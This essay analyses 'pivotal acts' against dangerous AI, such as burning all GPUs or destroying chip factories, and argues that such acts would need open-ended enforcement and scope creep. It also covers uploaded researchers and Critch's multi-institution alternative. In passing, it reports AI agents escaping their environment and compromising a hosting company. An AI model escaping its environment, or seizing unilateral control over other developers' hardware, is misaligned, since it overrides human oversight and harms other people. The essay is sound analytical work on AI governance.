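# Pivotal acts against dangerous AI and the growth of preventive control

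## What a pivotal act is and how a narrow measure can grow

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety, a pivotal act is a single action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), first defined the term in the 2010s. Most people who use it today mean an action that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI, and they usually imagine a developer carrying it out with its own powerful AI. The usual example is destroying the world's advanced AI chips.

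If every such chip vanished tonight, the factories that made them would still be standing, and their engineers would still have the designs. Researchers would still know how to train AI and could try it on older machines. Companies and governments would want their property back. To keep the chips gone, somebody would have to watch the factories, decide which new chips people may make, and check what becomes of the remaining computers. The dispute over how much of this follow-up a pivotal act needs, and whether the follow-up can stay small, extends from thought experiments to draft treaties and export controls.

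### The race argument

People who propose pivotal acts start from the claim that if an advanced AI could kill everyone when its makers get it wrong, one developer's care can't keep the world safe, because a careless competitor could still cause the disaster. In a hypothetical case, five careful developers each run a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, and a sixth runs a 20% risk. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the six causes a catastrophe is 1 − (0.99⁵ × 0.80), or about 24%. If the five careful developers cut their own risk to zero, the total falls only to 20%.

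Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* argues that there is a deadline for preventing disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Two years after the first actor becomes able to destroy the world with AGI, he writes, five more will be able to, followed by ever weaker actors with ever less computing power. He thinks an agreement among the leading developers to hold back would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

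Some of the leading companies reason from a similar premise. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how the AI company Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic concludes that it should keep building. It gains commercially from this conclusion, though that does not make the premise false. Yudkowsky also starts from the idea that a lone pause achieves little, but he concludes that somebody must stop all the others.

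The argument holds only if a single failure can be unrecoverable. Humanity recovers from the careless use of many technologies. Yudkowsky himself gives the example of robotic cars that all malfunction at once and run people over, a disaster humanity would recover from. AI failures so far have also been recoverable. In August 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI agents at OpenAI escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its development work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has since written that no lab has solved alignment (getting an AI to do reliably what its makers intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Someone who expects every future failure to leave time for a pause like OpenAI's has little reason to want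 a pivotal act.

### Why chips are the usual target

An AI developer needs skilled people, data, algorithms and computing power, which the field calls compute. People can email knowledge and software across a border, but compute comes from physical chips that someone has to manufacture, ship, house and power. The most common type of chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which does many calculations at once. Analysts often measure capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100 chip from the American company Nvidia.

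The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. *Close the gates* (2023), an essay against building superhuman general-purpose AI, estimates that about 10²⁵ FLOP is enough for good performance across a wide range of intellectual tasks. An H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip would need about 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 300 years. Ten thousand chips would need about twelve days at full speed, and longer in practice. That many chips are hard to hide because they need a large building and a lot of electricity.

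This is why advanced chips look like a chokepoint, meaning a scarce, visible input whose control is enough to control the dangerous activity. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky accordingly called for shutting down all large GPU clusters, where companies refine the most powerful AIs. But a rule that limits FLOP, the basic unit, also has to specify how inspectors should count them, because hardware performance can vary tenfold with the precision of the arithmetic.

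### What the term covers

Yudkowsky wrote the term up in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles that he helped to found. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, whose present wording dates from late 2021, applies the term to "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Yudkowsky called it a guarded term, asking readers not to stretch it because he expected them to be tempted. People who learn that a favourite project matters less than they had hoped can nearly always find some chain of events by which it might still help. In one of his examples, a researcher takes a grant for AI safety and writes about robotic trucks and unemployment. The researcher can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that this hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Even if every link holds, the paper is only one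 of many small influences on the outcome.

Yudkowsky compares AI research to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, AIs substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. A red ace is a good outcome, a black ace is a catastrophe, and dealing continues until an ace turns up. A card that slows the dealing by 1% changes nothing important. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable, but it doesn't fundamentally change the game. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal.

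At first "pivotal" covered any event of this size, good or bad, including an AI wiping out humanity. Researchers had no short word for the good events alone, so by late 2021 they had narrowed the term to those. In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, Raemon recalls hearing people discuss the term only from 2020, and far more after MIRI released a set of conversations in 2021. He suspects that most people picked it up from context, and complains that many now use it for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades.

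Under Arbital's definition, a delay counts as a pivotal act only if it leads to something decisive. One reader of Raemon's post proposed delaying AGI by ten years and using that time to solve alignment. Another preferred acts that allow a delay of any length, because plans that need a novel discovery by a fixed date tend to fail. This second version is safer against bad luck in research, but it also restricts other people for as long as the delay is needed, a drawback the discussion did not address.

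Another reader wanted to drop the term. This reader argued that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of defence, whereas talk of pivotal acts encourages people to attempt heroics. The reply was that AGI is a new kind of event, so we can learn little about it from complex systems in general. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch objects to the single "act" but not to the "pivot". He proposes a pivotal process, in which many institutions reach the same outcome through many separate acts.

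Arbital's examples of potential pivotal acts include an AI that prevents the origin of all hostile superintelligences, "in the nice case, only temporarily". Arbital also lists a unified world government with a powerful regime for monitoring dangerous technologies, but only as a borderline case. Yudkowsky lists prevention and monitoring separately, but it is far from obvious that anyone could keep up prevention for long without a good deal of monitoring.

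### An AI that does one thing

A single act is appealing partly for engineering reasons. An AI with open-ended goals would have to get a great many human values right, but an AI built for one bounded job might have to get much less right. Yudkowsky therefore looks for a pivotal act that an AI could carry out while lacking other abilities, which would make the AI much safer to build. Harmlessness alone is easy to achieve. Google Maps is safe in this sense, he remarks, and so is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, but neither can stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

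In *Minimality principle*, Yudkowsky (2017) proposes that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents the AGIs right behind it from destroying the world six months later. He measures danger by the kind of thinking the plan demands of the AI, not by how many risky-looking things happen in the world. So a plan can be minimal in his sense and still impose a great deal on people. Suppose an AI could enforce a ban either with some ingenious new technology or by reading everybody's messages. Reading messages might require duller and better understood thinking, and the rule would then favour it.

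By 2022 Yudkowsky had little hope left that a limited AI could perform a pivotal act. *AGI Ruin* argues that no AI weak enough to be safe could do anything powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. It also argues that abilities generalise, so a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. An AI able to burn all the world's GPUs, his usual example of how much power a pivotal act requires, could therefore do much else besides. If he is right, designers cannot keep the act narrow by building an AI that can do only one thing. Even if he is wrong and such an AI is possible, its owners still have to decide how large its one task should be.

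### Coverage, means and duration

The scope of a measure is what it covers, how intrusive its methods are, and how long it lasts. Scope creep is growth in any of these.

Smoking restrictions expanded in Princeton, New Jersey, after the health commission made a rule about cigarette machines. In 1993, the commission's vice chairwoman told the New York Times that there was no slippery slope to a total ban on smoking in public places, because the commission was concerned with minors' access to the machines. The commission later banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments*.

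The means of control can change while its coverage stays the same. For example, a city that adds face recognition to its street-corner cameras watches the same corners more intrusively. The duration of control can also grow, as when governments announce a six-month pause on large training runs and then renew it every six months because nobody has solved the problem. The usual safeguard against such extensions is an exit condition, a stated test for when a restriction ends.

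Narrowing a measure on one dimension can also expand it on another. In his TIME article, Yudkowsky calls for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He considers a single exemption, for AIs trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, but says he would drop it at once if it complicated matters. The exemption would narrow the moratorium's coverage, but it probably would complicate matters, because inspectors would have to look inside the exempt projects to check that they are about biology.

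### Required growth and function creep

A measure can grow for two different reasons. Required growth is growth the measure needs to achieve its original aim. Function creep is the use of a power or system for purposes beyond its original one.

Algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, can force a narrow measure to grow in order to stay effective. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today and that better methods halve this figure every year. To keep working, a ban must lower its limit to 10²⁵ ÷ 2ᵗ FLOP after *t* years. After ten years the limit is about 10²² FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in under four months. Inspectors who began with large data centres would then have to account for individual chips. The halving rate is invented, but a slower rate would only delay this result. The alternative is to stop research on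 better methods, in which case the ban would cover ideas as well as machines.

If the same inspectors passed their records to the tax office, or to police looking for dissidents, it would be function creep, and the ban on dangerous AI would work no better than before. The Dutch legal scholar Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase and that nobody had analysed it. Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Each addition looks like a small extension, but eventually the system has become something different without any debate. People who call the change function creep are demanding that debate. A critic writing for the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, objects that such definitions make creep look exceptional, when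 algorithmic systems routinely gain new uses and the risk exists wherever somebody holds data. On that view, the designers of a chip registry should assume from the start that someone will want to use it for another purpose.

While Koops describes what a system has turned into, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh explains how one step leads to the next. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), he defines a slippery slope as any case in which decision A, which you may like, materially raises the chance that others will bring about decision B, which you oppose. What matters is whether others will draw the line between A and B, not whether a clear line exists.

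Of Volokh's many mechanisms, the "enforcement need" slope is closest to required growth. He imagines voters deciding on marijuana laws, where any change needs 55% support. A proposal to go straight from legality to a harshly enforced ban gets 50% and fails. A lightly enforced ban gets 60% and passes. But 20% of voters, who had wanted marijuana to stay legal, dislike an unenforced law even more than a strict one. They now switch sides, and harsh enforcement passes with 60%. A later proposal to make marijuana legal again gets only 50% and fails, even though nobody's values have changed.

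Volokh once missed a case of this himself. He wrote a newspaper article supporting cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights, and readers pointed out that drivers could hide their faces with floppy hats and large sunglasses. The city would then come under pressure to fine the car's owner, whoever was driving. Economists had noticed something similar. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Mario Rizzo and Douglas Glen Whitman credit Sanford Ikeda with analysing the inherent tendencies of state intervention in the economy to expand.

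The "cost-lowering" slope leads more readily to function creep. If a government does not know who owns guns, it has to search every home to confiscate them, which is expensive and would enrage people. Once owners have registered, the police need only visit those who fail to hand their guns in, and the register may provide legal grounds for a search. Confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, although Volokh says it is impossible to be sure that registration helped cause it. A single system can contribute to both slopes. If inspectors need a register of chips to enforce a ban, creating it also makes every other use of the register cheaper.

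Required growth and function creep call for different evidence. To show that growth is required, one has to show that the measure fails without it, for instance because smugglers get enough chips through or developers reach the forbidden capability under the limit. Much of this is technical, and people can study it beforehand. An official's word is poor evidence that growth is required, since leaders often find it easier to ask for a bit more enforcement than to admit a mistake, as Volokh observes. The stricter version may also fail. Evidence about function creep concerns institutions: who holds the records, what else they would like to do with them, and what their predecessors did with similar ones. History is of limited help here. Volokh largely avoided case studies because it is hard to tell whether A caused B or B would have happened anyway.

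Legal limits are the natural remedy for function creep. Legislators can restrict what officials may use a register for and require them to delete old entries. When they pass a law permitting a first step, they can also have it ban the feared next step, as Volokh suggests for red-light cameras, though a later legislature may repeal the ban. A constitutional right is harder to undo, and it can make people more willing to accept a small burden because they no longer fear the large one.

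Limits like these can defeat a measure that has to grow. A law that permanently bars inspectors from looking below 10²⁵ FLOP protects the owners of small computers, but it also makes the ban useless once algorithmic progress allows dangerous AI to be trained with less compute than that. Supporters would have to find a lasting chokepoint, meet an exit condition before the old chokepoint stops working, or accept a wider scope. Volokh advises moderates who like a mild law but fear a strict one to estimate, before they vote, how many of their current allies will back the strict law once the mild one is in force. For a ban on dangerous AI, the equivalent is to write down what inspectors would have to control in its tenth year and decide whether to support a ban with that scope.

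## Destroying the world's AI chips

In September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky argued on a chat server about how hard it is to align a powerful AI. Ngo was the more hopeful. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, a few developers would have AGI to themselves for somewhere between three months and two years. He thought one of them would have to use its AGI within that time to keep developers who built AGI later from destroying the world. His example of an act powerful enough to do this was melting every GPU on Earth. *AGI Ruin*, published the following year, repeats the example as "burn all GPUs".

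Yudkowsky says he does not advocate destroying the world's AI chips and uses the example only to test proposals for making AI safe. He asks whether a proposal would work on an AI that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. Many fail, he writes, because the AI either couldn't do anything so powerful or wouldn't be easy to align if it could. The example also shows how far any such act lies outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people treat as politically acceptable. If anyone is outraged by it, he can truthfully answer that he isn't planning to do it.

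He has a technical reason for rejecting the plan. Machines that hunted for chips worldwide would have to cope with endlessly varied surroundings without hurting anyone, and their makers would have to get all those details right. He calls the example "a mild overestimate" of the power required and has an easier act in mind, but he doesn't name it in either text, so readers can't judge whether it would need less follow-up than destroying the chips.

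### Why Yudkowsky rejects weaker acts

Ngo suggested a gentler candidate, an AI that makes progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than melting the chips, because an AI that solves alignment has to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail, whereas the chip-melting AI could stick to engineering. He much preferred an AI that only proves mathematical theorems. If such an AI could save the world, he said, building it would immediately become the obvious line of research. But he knew of no theorem whose proof would stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

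By a weak act, Yudkowsky means one that needs only an AI too feeble to be dangerous, even if its goals are wrong. *AGI Ruin* rules out such acts with a dilemma. If people could carry out the act without AI, they could do it today and would have no reason to wait. If they can't, it is because they face opponents about as capable as themselves who don't want to be stopped. They then need an AI that can work out what they could not, and such an AI is no longer weak enough to be safe. He dismisses, for example, a suggestion to improve public debate by releasing a language model on Twitter. He writes that this would not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later, and that if someone did stop Facebook, an open-source group might destroy it a year later.

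The first half of this argument is the weaker one. People often fail to do things within their power because they haven't agreed to do them. Governments know where the advanced chip factories are and could close them without superhuman insight. Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the conversations with Ngo and Yudkowsky, said that one of the two large disagreements was over how easily politics, or AI systems too limited to be frightening, could end the period of danger. If politics can end it, the decisive act is a law or treaty, with inspectors from the first day. Otherwise a developer has to act alone, which leaves the question of what happens afterwards.

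### How fast the chips would come back

Suppose that somebody destroys every AI chip but nothing else. If the stock of chips had been doubling every year, a rate assumed here for illustration, the factories must have made half of it in the past year. At that rate, they would replace 1% of the stock in about a week (0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 years) and all of it in two years, or in one year if their output kept doubling too.

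The research group Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. In the last quarter of that year, the five largest suppliers shipped about 4.5 million, including 2.96 million from Nvidia and 976,000 from Google, according to a chart from the data-graphics site Voronoi. At that rate, roughly 49,000 a day, replacing 1% of all the chips ever sold would take about four days.

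Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. If growth continues at this rate, each doubling period adds about as much capacity as all earlier periods combined, so replacing the whole stock would take about nine months, however large the stock is.

| | 1% of the stock | All of it, output flat | All of it, output growing |
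|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration (stock doubles yearly) | 1 week | 2 years | 1 year |
| Estimates for the end of 2025 | 4 days | 13 months | 8 to 9 months |

Newer figures fit the trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026. That is about twice Google's figure from three quarters earlier. If the whole industry has kept pace, the stock was a little over 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026, and factories were adding nearly 100,000 a day. The recovery times hardly change, because factory output has grown along with the stock.

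These numbers are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and that it counts the operations a chip can theoretically perform. If the estimates of stock and output were off by that much in opposite directions, replacing 1% of the stock would take two to nine days. Buyers also have to install the chips. Epoch AI's estimate of the running stock allows three months for this, though installation might be faster with thousands of empty data centres already connected to power.

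A developer could resume training before the whole stock was replaced. At the rate of production at the end of 2025, factories could make 10,000 chips in five hours, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in twelve days. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI would take. If it took a hundred times more, 10²⁷ FLOP, 100,000 chips could train it in four months, and factories could make those chips in two days. Developers might be able to start from existing models, because a trained model is a file on a storage drive and would survive the loss of the chips that produced it. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one.

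If the factories survive, destroying the chips delays dangerous AI by some months. A longer delay requires someone to decide what the factories may make and who may buy it.

### Destroying the factories as well

A single company in Taiwan manufactures nearly all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Losing its factories would set the industry back much further than losing the chips. It would also make monitoring easier at first, because watchers would only need to look for new advanced factories, which are large and need rare machinery.

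In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's examples, one participant said even this wouldn't be pivotal. They argued that a generation later, people would have rebuilt the factories, or algorithms would have improved so much that old machines were enough, and the world wouldn't obviously be better off. Another replied that if AI would otherwise kill everyone within six months to two years, a ten-year delay gives researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. But if alignment still isn't solved after ten years, whoever destroyed the factories has to destroy the rebuilt ones or stop people from finishing them.

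Algorithmic progress would make the second round harder than the first. In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed an OpenAI analysis which found that better methods had cut the compute needed for a fixed task 44-fold in seven years. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about 220-fold in ten years, so a training run that needed 10,000 chips before the destruction would need about 45 of the same chips ten years later. Progress would probably be slower in a world without large computers, since researchers would have nothing to test their ideas on, but Yudkowsky doubts that it would run out. He would not be surprised if people could eventually fit an AGI onto a home computer from 1995, although that might take a century or a millennium.

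He did grant that the great powers might be able to contain AGI for seven years of such progress if they controlled all the chips for training AI and closed the public GPU farms. But he was imagining an AGI more like nuclear weapons than he expects the real one to be, in that nobody would gain from making it more powerful and everyone would know exactly where the danger began. He also worried about a change in methods as large as the arrival of deep learning, which would force governments to lock down individual GPUs. One reader also concluded that control might have to extend from factories and supply chains to every chip.

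The rebuilding time also depends on how much knowledge survives. If the designs and the engineers' know-how disappeared along with the factories, the industry might need decades to recover. But erasing that knowledge would require targeting archives and experts, which is far more intrusive than destroying machines. If the knowledge survives, rebuilding the factories should take less time than building the first ones did, because the builders would already know that the chips work and roughly how to make them. Knowledge of AI methods would survive too, since researchers publish so much of it.

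The hardest case to rule out is a single state that rebuilds in secret, and destroying the chips would greatly increase what that state could gain. Huawei, the smallest of the five suppliers in the Voronoi chart, shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. A hidden programme making chips at a tenth of that rate would have the equivalent of about 13,000 H100s after three months, enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in nine days. That was less than a tenth of one percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, but after the destruction the programme's owner would have the only large AI computer on Earth.

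A secret chip factory would be harder to build than a secret computer room, which counts in favour of inspection. Past arms treaties suggest that inspection matters. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversation, pointed out that the treaty against biological weapons had no provisions for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme anyway. Nuclear and chemical agreements did have such provisions, and in his view they worked. He attributes the difference to the great powers caring less about biological weapons. The comparison therefore can't show that inspection alone made the difference, but a ban on new chips without inspection would have a poor precedent.

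### Keeping the chips gone

In another forum exchange, a participant explaining the idea of a pivotal act conceded that melting the GPUs would not be one on its own, because people would also have to be stopped from building new ones. The participant did not think this would take an army and suggested two alternatives, without claiming that either was realistic. An AGI might use propaganda to turn the public against AI, or it might build machines that keep destroying GPUs, are very hard to get rid of, and do little else.

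The other side replied that the concession proved their point. They argued that any act that counted as pivotal would force the developer's team to become an "AGI-powered world government", which would be very difficult to do safely. They saw mass propaganda as just another way of governing the world. They thought the automatic destroyer was a cute idea, but said people would find ways around its definition of a GPU.

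A serious objection to the automatic destroyer is that chip designers could study what the machines look for and build an AI chip that doesn't match. Ordinary processors can also do much of the same work as GPUs, as a participant in a related discussion pointed out. Another asked whether the machines would target every computer above 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about the speed of one H100. If so, how would they recognise a computer, and what would they do about a network of many small ones? A destroyer with a fixed definition of its targets would stay narrow but gradually stop working. If its owners could update the definition, it might keep working, but they would have to follow chip design all over the world and keep deciding what else to forbid, even if machines did all the enforcing.

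One participant described a stricter version of the example, in which machines melt all GPU farms and also prevent anyone from connecting more than one GPU in a new system. They considered this pivotal because it would suspend AGI development indefinitely, "pending an unlock". It would also spare people who own a single graphics card. But somebody would have to control the restriction and decide when to lift it. And if algorithmic progress made one GPU enough to develop AGI, the limit would have to fall to zero.

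The label "world government" describes this body's rank much better than its scope. A body that only controls chips has no need to levy taxes or run schools, but on chips it would have to overrule every government on Earth, including those with nuclear weapons, and it could do so only with superior force. That force would not be limited to chips. Yudkowsky himself remarked in the same discussion that machines able to find and melt GPU farms could probably melt other things too, or be used to threaten to do so. The tool itself therefore creates a risk of function creep from the start.

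The developer would immediately make enemies. According to Epoch AI, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so most of the destroyed property would belong to companies in one very powerful country. A commenter predicted that the nearest authorities would arrest the team, confiscate its AGI and put it to other uses. Yudkowsky could not see any current laboratory owner or government knowingly going along with a pivotal act. Still, he found it much easier to imagine Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, making an emergency pact with Singapore than to see how anyone would safely align the AI for the job. The commenter doubted that a small state could keep such an AI when every major government was tempted to take it. Yudkowsky replied that Singapore looks less attractive to threaten if its ally can find and melt arbitrary objects.

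That answer may be right, but it means the act would no longer be narrow. The team would be safe only because its AI could do far more than destroy chips and everyone knew it. Yudkowsky acknowledges this problem by counting whatever the team must do before or afterwards to keep the situation from breaking down as part of the difficulty of any pivotal act. By that standard, burning the GPUs would be the first step of a policy with no stated end.

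### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

Some acts on Yudkowsky's list do not suppress anyone. In one example, a limited AI builds a device that scans human brains and simulates them on a computer. The developer uses it to copy fifty researchers and runs the copies, known as uploads, at 10,000 times normal speed. After one month, each upload has lived through about 833 years, and together they have done some 42,000 person-years of work. The team could check its reasoning as often as it liked before anyone else caught up.

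Yudkowsky counts this as pivotal although it neither saves nor destroys the world by itself. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer be racing at the same speed as everyone else. He thinks centuries of unhurried work could make the difference between a very good future and a worthless one.

The act's scope looks tiny compared with a ban on chips, because it covers only fifty people and the computers they run on. Everyone else may keep their GPUs, nobody has to inspect a factory, and the act could be finished in a month. It also doesn't require defining a dangerous chip, a definition that others could evade.

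A standard objection to the idea is that anyone who can simulate fifty people at such speeds has the computing power to run AIs at least as capable as people, so dangerous AI would probably arrive first. One reply is that a limited AI might design both the scanner and the fast computers without being dangerous itself, though it may not be good enough at neuroscience. The person who suggested this called the scenario "kind of silly".

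Suppose it works anyway, and after a month the uploads produce a reliable alignment method. Everyone who was building AI before is still in the world. In the hypothetical case of six developers, even if the five careful ones adopt the new method, the careless sixth leaves a 20% risk of catastrophe. Somebody has to persuade or force the sixth developer, and every later one, to adopt it. Alternatively, the first developer could build an aligned superintelligence and rely on it to protect everyone. It would have to be able to stop careless projects, so the power to suppress them would return after the research.

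A much better method for keeping AI under control would make all of this easier. Most developers don't want to lose control of their own AI, and they might adopt a reliable method without any pressure if it had few drawbacks. How much suppression remains depends on those drawbacks. If there were none, only people who want to do harm would have a reason to refuse the method. If it made an AI much slower or less useful, many more developers would refuse it, and somebody would have to inspect them.

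The uploads also need guarding. A rival that stole the scanner could run its own researchers, and a government that seized the computers would control fifty minds that think 10,000 times faster than its officials. Supervision from outside would be almost impossible, because about 190 years would pass for the uploads between weekly checks. The group would therefore have to enforce any rules itself.

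### Time pressure inside the group

Thomas Cederborg argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* that such a group could end up in a hurry even with no competitors left. In his scenario, which he makes as favourable as he can, a limited AI uploads a group of people and permanently removes all threats from other projects, without having to interfere with them. It keeps everyone calm and sane, and it guarantees that the group's next AI will pursue exactly the goal they choose. He calls that next AI a Sovereign, an AI meant to reorganise the world. A majority of the group can vote to launch it or to take away a member's vote.

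The members of Cederborg's group have been making themselves smarter in stages, testing each new version of the method on only a quarter of the group as a precaution. After the upload, the quarter who received the latest version discover that it has changed their values. If the others notice, they may take away this quarter's votes. If nobody notices and the improvements continue, the next generation's values may shift again, and this quarter will lose influence anyway. Their only chance to protect what they now care about is to launch a Sovereign soon.

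A popular design already exists, and nobody has found anything wrong with it, although the group had planned to study it for much longer. The newest members are the cleverest and probably the most persuasive. They can argue, correctly in this story, that waiting is dangerous because the next generation might have strange values and hide them.

The danger is that the design has a flaw nobody has had time to find. As evidence that such flaws can stay hidden, Cederborg cites coherent extrapolated volition, a family of proposals in which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. In one prominent version, a sort of parliament represents everyone's wishes. This version gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and the problem went unnoticed for years. A group that is good at building an AI to specification may be no better than anyone else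 at seeing such problems. Cederborg compares this to a moon landing, where putting a man on the moon takes a different skill from predicting how the project will affect society.

In his second scenario, which does not depend on uploads, the citizens of a country control the limited AI, and it will launch a Sovereign if two thirds of them vote for it. A large majority favours one design, but a minority with different values grows every year. If support stands at 70% and falls by one point a year, the majority has little more than three years to act. Its members may decide to accept the risk of an imperfect design while they still have the votes.

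Cederborg acknowledges that every added detail makes a scenario less likely. He offers the first scenario as a counterexample to people who feel sure that a pivotal act would leave plenty of time to choose a goal, so it only has to be possible. The second is more persuasive because its most unusual assumption is a majority that expects to lose. Readers also disagreed about whether he was describing a pivotal act. One objected that an act that fails to buy ample time isn't pivotal. Another replied that Yudkowsky's definition only requires an act to raise the odds of success drastically. Cederborg changed his title anyway, and another reader concluded that people may not be able to know in advance whether an act will be pivotal.

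The remedies for internal time pressure are also forms of control. The group could program the limited AI to refuse any launch for a thousand subjective years, but then nobody could shorten the wait if the reasons for it disappeared. The group's members could examine one another for changes in their values, but this would require surveillance of minds, which chip inspectors would not need. The uploaded-researchers act leaves outsiders alone during the research, but it makes how a small group is governed extremely important.

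### Restraint by whoever acts

In his 2022 essay *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares responds to the objection that a few people shouldn't have so much control over what happens to everyone. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI. Since there is none, he thinks the task falls to whoever is in a position to prevent the catastrophe. But he agrees that it would be wrong for this small group to decide how the future should go.

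Soares's solution is for the group to first stabilise the world so that nobody can destroy it with AI. The group then hands the larger questions to some healthy process that leaves room for moral progress, without locking in its own values or anyone else's. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morality 2,000 years ago. People today would probably be no better at choosing values for all time. He argues that much of the problem goes away if the group makes no lasting decisions until the immediate danger is over and doesn't rush them afterwards.

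He gives several reasons to expect such restraint. Science has a good record on difficult problems when it has enough time. The alignment researchers he knows assume that the future should not belong to one person or nation. And any group that managed to align a powerful AI would have shown unusual competence and good sense, which he believes go together with a willingness to give power away.

The last of these reasons is the least convincing. Technical skill and modesty about power are different qualities, and a group might well align its AI while under the direction of a government or company with other plans. Cederborg's majority also finds it hard to refuse to rush. Soares describes how a good group would behave, but he gives outsiders no way to check whether a group is good or to stop one that isn't.

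A critic of the essay objected to the handover itself, arguing that no procedure for letting values develop is neutral, because somebody has to choose whose wishes count and how to combine them, and different choices lead to different futures. The critic did not regard this as a disaster and only wanted Soares to admit it. A defender answered that people's values have converged a good deal over history and would probably converge further on large questions such as slavery, while a rich civilisation could let individuals decide the rest for themselves. On this view, the choice of procedure still matters, but many reasonable choices would lead to acceptable results.

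The restraint Soares describes concerns values, and a group could exercise it fully while controlling every chip factory in the world. The essay doesn't discuss what stabilising the world would involve from day to day. If the group has destroyed the chips, the immediate danger is over only while someone prevents new ones from being made. The group therefore can't hand over the future and dissolve. It also has to pass the means of control to its successors, or keep them until an aligned AI or some lasting agreement makes them unnecessary.

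## Critch's alternative: a shutdown system built by many institutions

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch set out his alternative to a pivotal act in two essays in 2022. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, published in April, criticises the idea that an AI company should shut down all its rivals by force. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published in June, describes how many states and companies might build a shutdown system together. If they did, nobody would have to rely on the restraint of a small group that controls the world's chips.

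### The argument Critch rejects

Critch had heard dozens of people make the same version of the race argument for a pivotal act, and at least a dozen of them told him they weren't joking. They argued that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI let other projects continue, one of those projects would probably build an unsafe one. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy everyone else's AI hardware.

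Critch accepts both premises, except that he would write "the world allows" instead of "the group allows". The premises imply that somebody has to stop unsafe projects, but not that the company with the AGI has to do it. Critch expects a company building AGI to develop other surprising abilities well before it succeeds. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who hadn't believed they were possible, and the outsiders can then help bring in regulation. He doesn't want to leave the whole job to governments, but he sees no need for one company to do all the work or make all the judgements.

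One reader replied that the people who make this argument aren't committing a fallacy, but are much more pessimistic than Critch about persuading global institutions to act. The reader added that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that someone who can't get the United Nations to care about AI gains nothing by saying the problem is the UN's job. If the reader is right, the argument has an unstated premise that outsiders won't act in time, and Critch has to show that this premise is false.

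People who believe this premise may help to make it true. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky passes on Critch's reminder that gloom about coordination can be a self-fulfilling prophecy. A little evidence also supports Critch. By 2026, Axios was describing AI labs as begging for someone to slow the race, so companies had begun to turn to outsiders, as he hoped, though his plan still depends on the outsiders responding.

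Another reader suggested treating technical and political ability as substitutes. Someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and someone who already ruled the world would need no advanced AI. Any realistic plan needs some of both. Critch welcomed this idea. It gives a technical reason to prefer his approach, because a plan that relies more on politics can use a weaker AI, which is easier to align and test.

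### The harm of planning a pivotal act

Critch argues that a company does damage by intending to shut down its rivals, even if it never gets the chance. The company would first have to hire people willing to take a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. These people would find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which would stop wanting to work with them.

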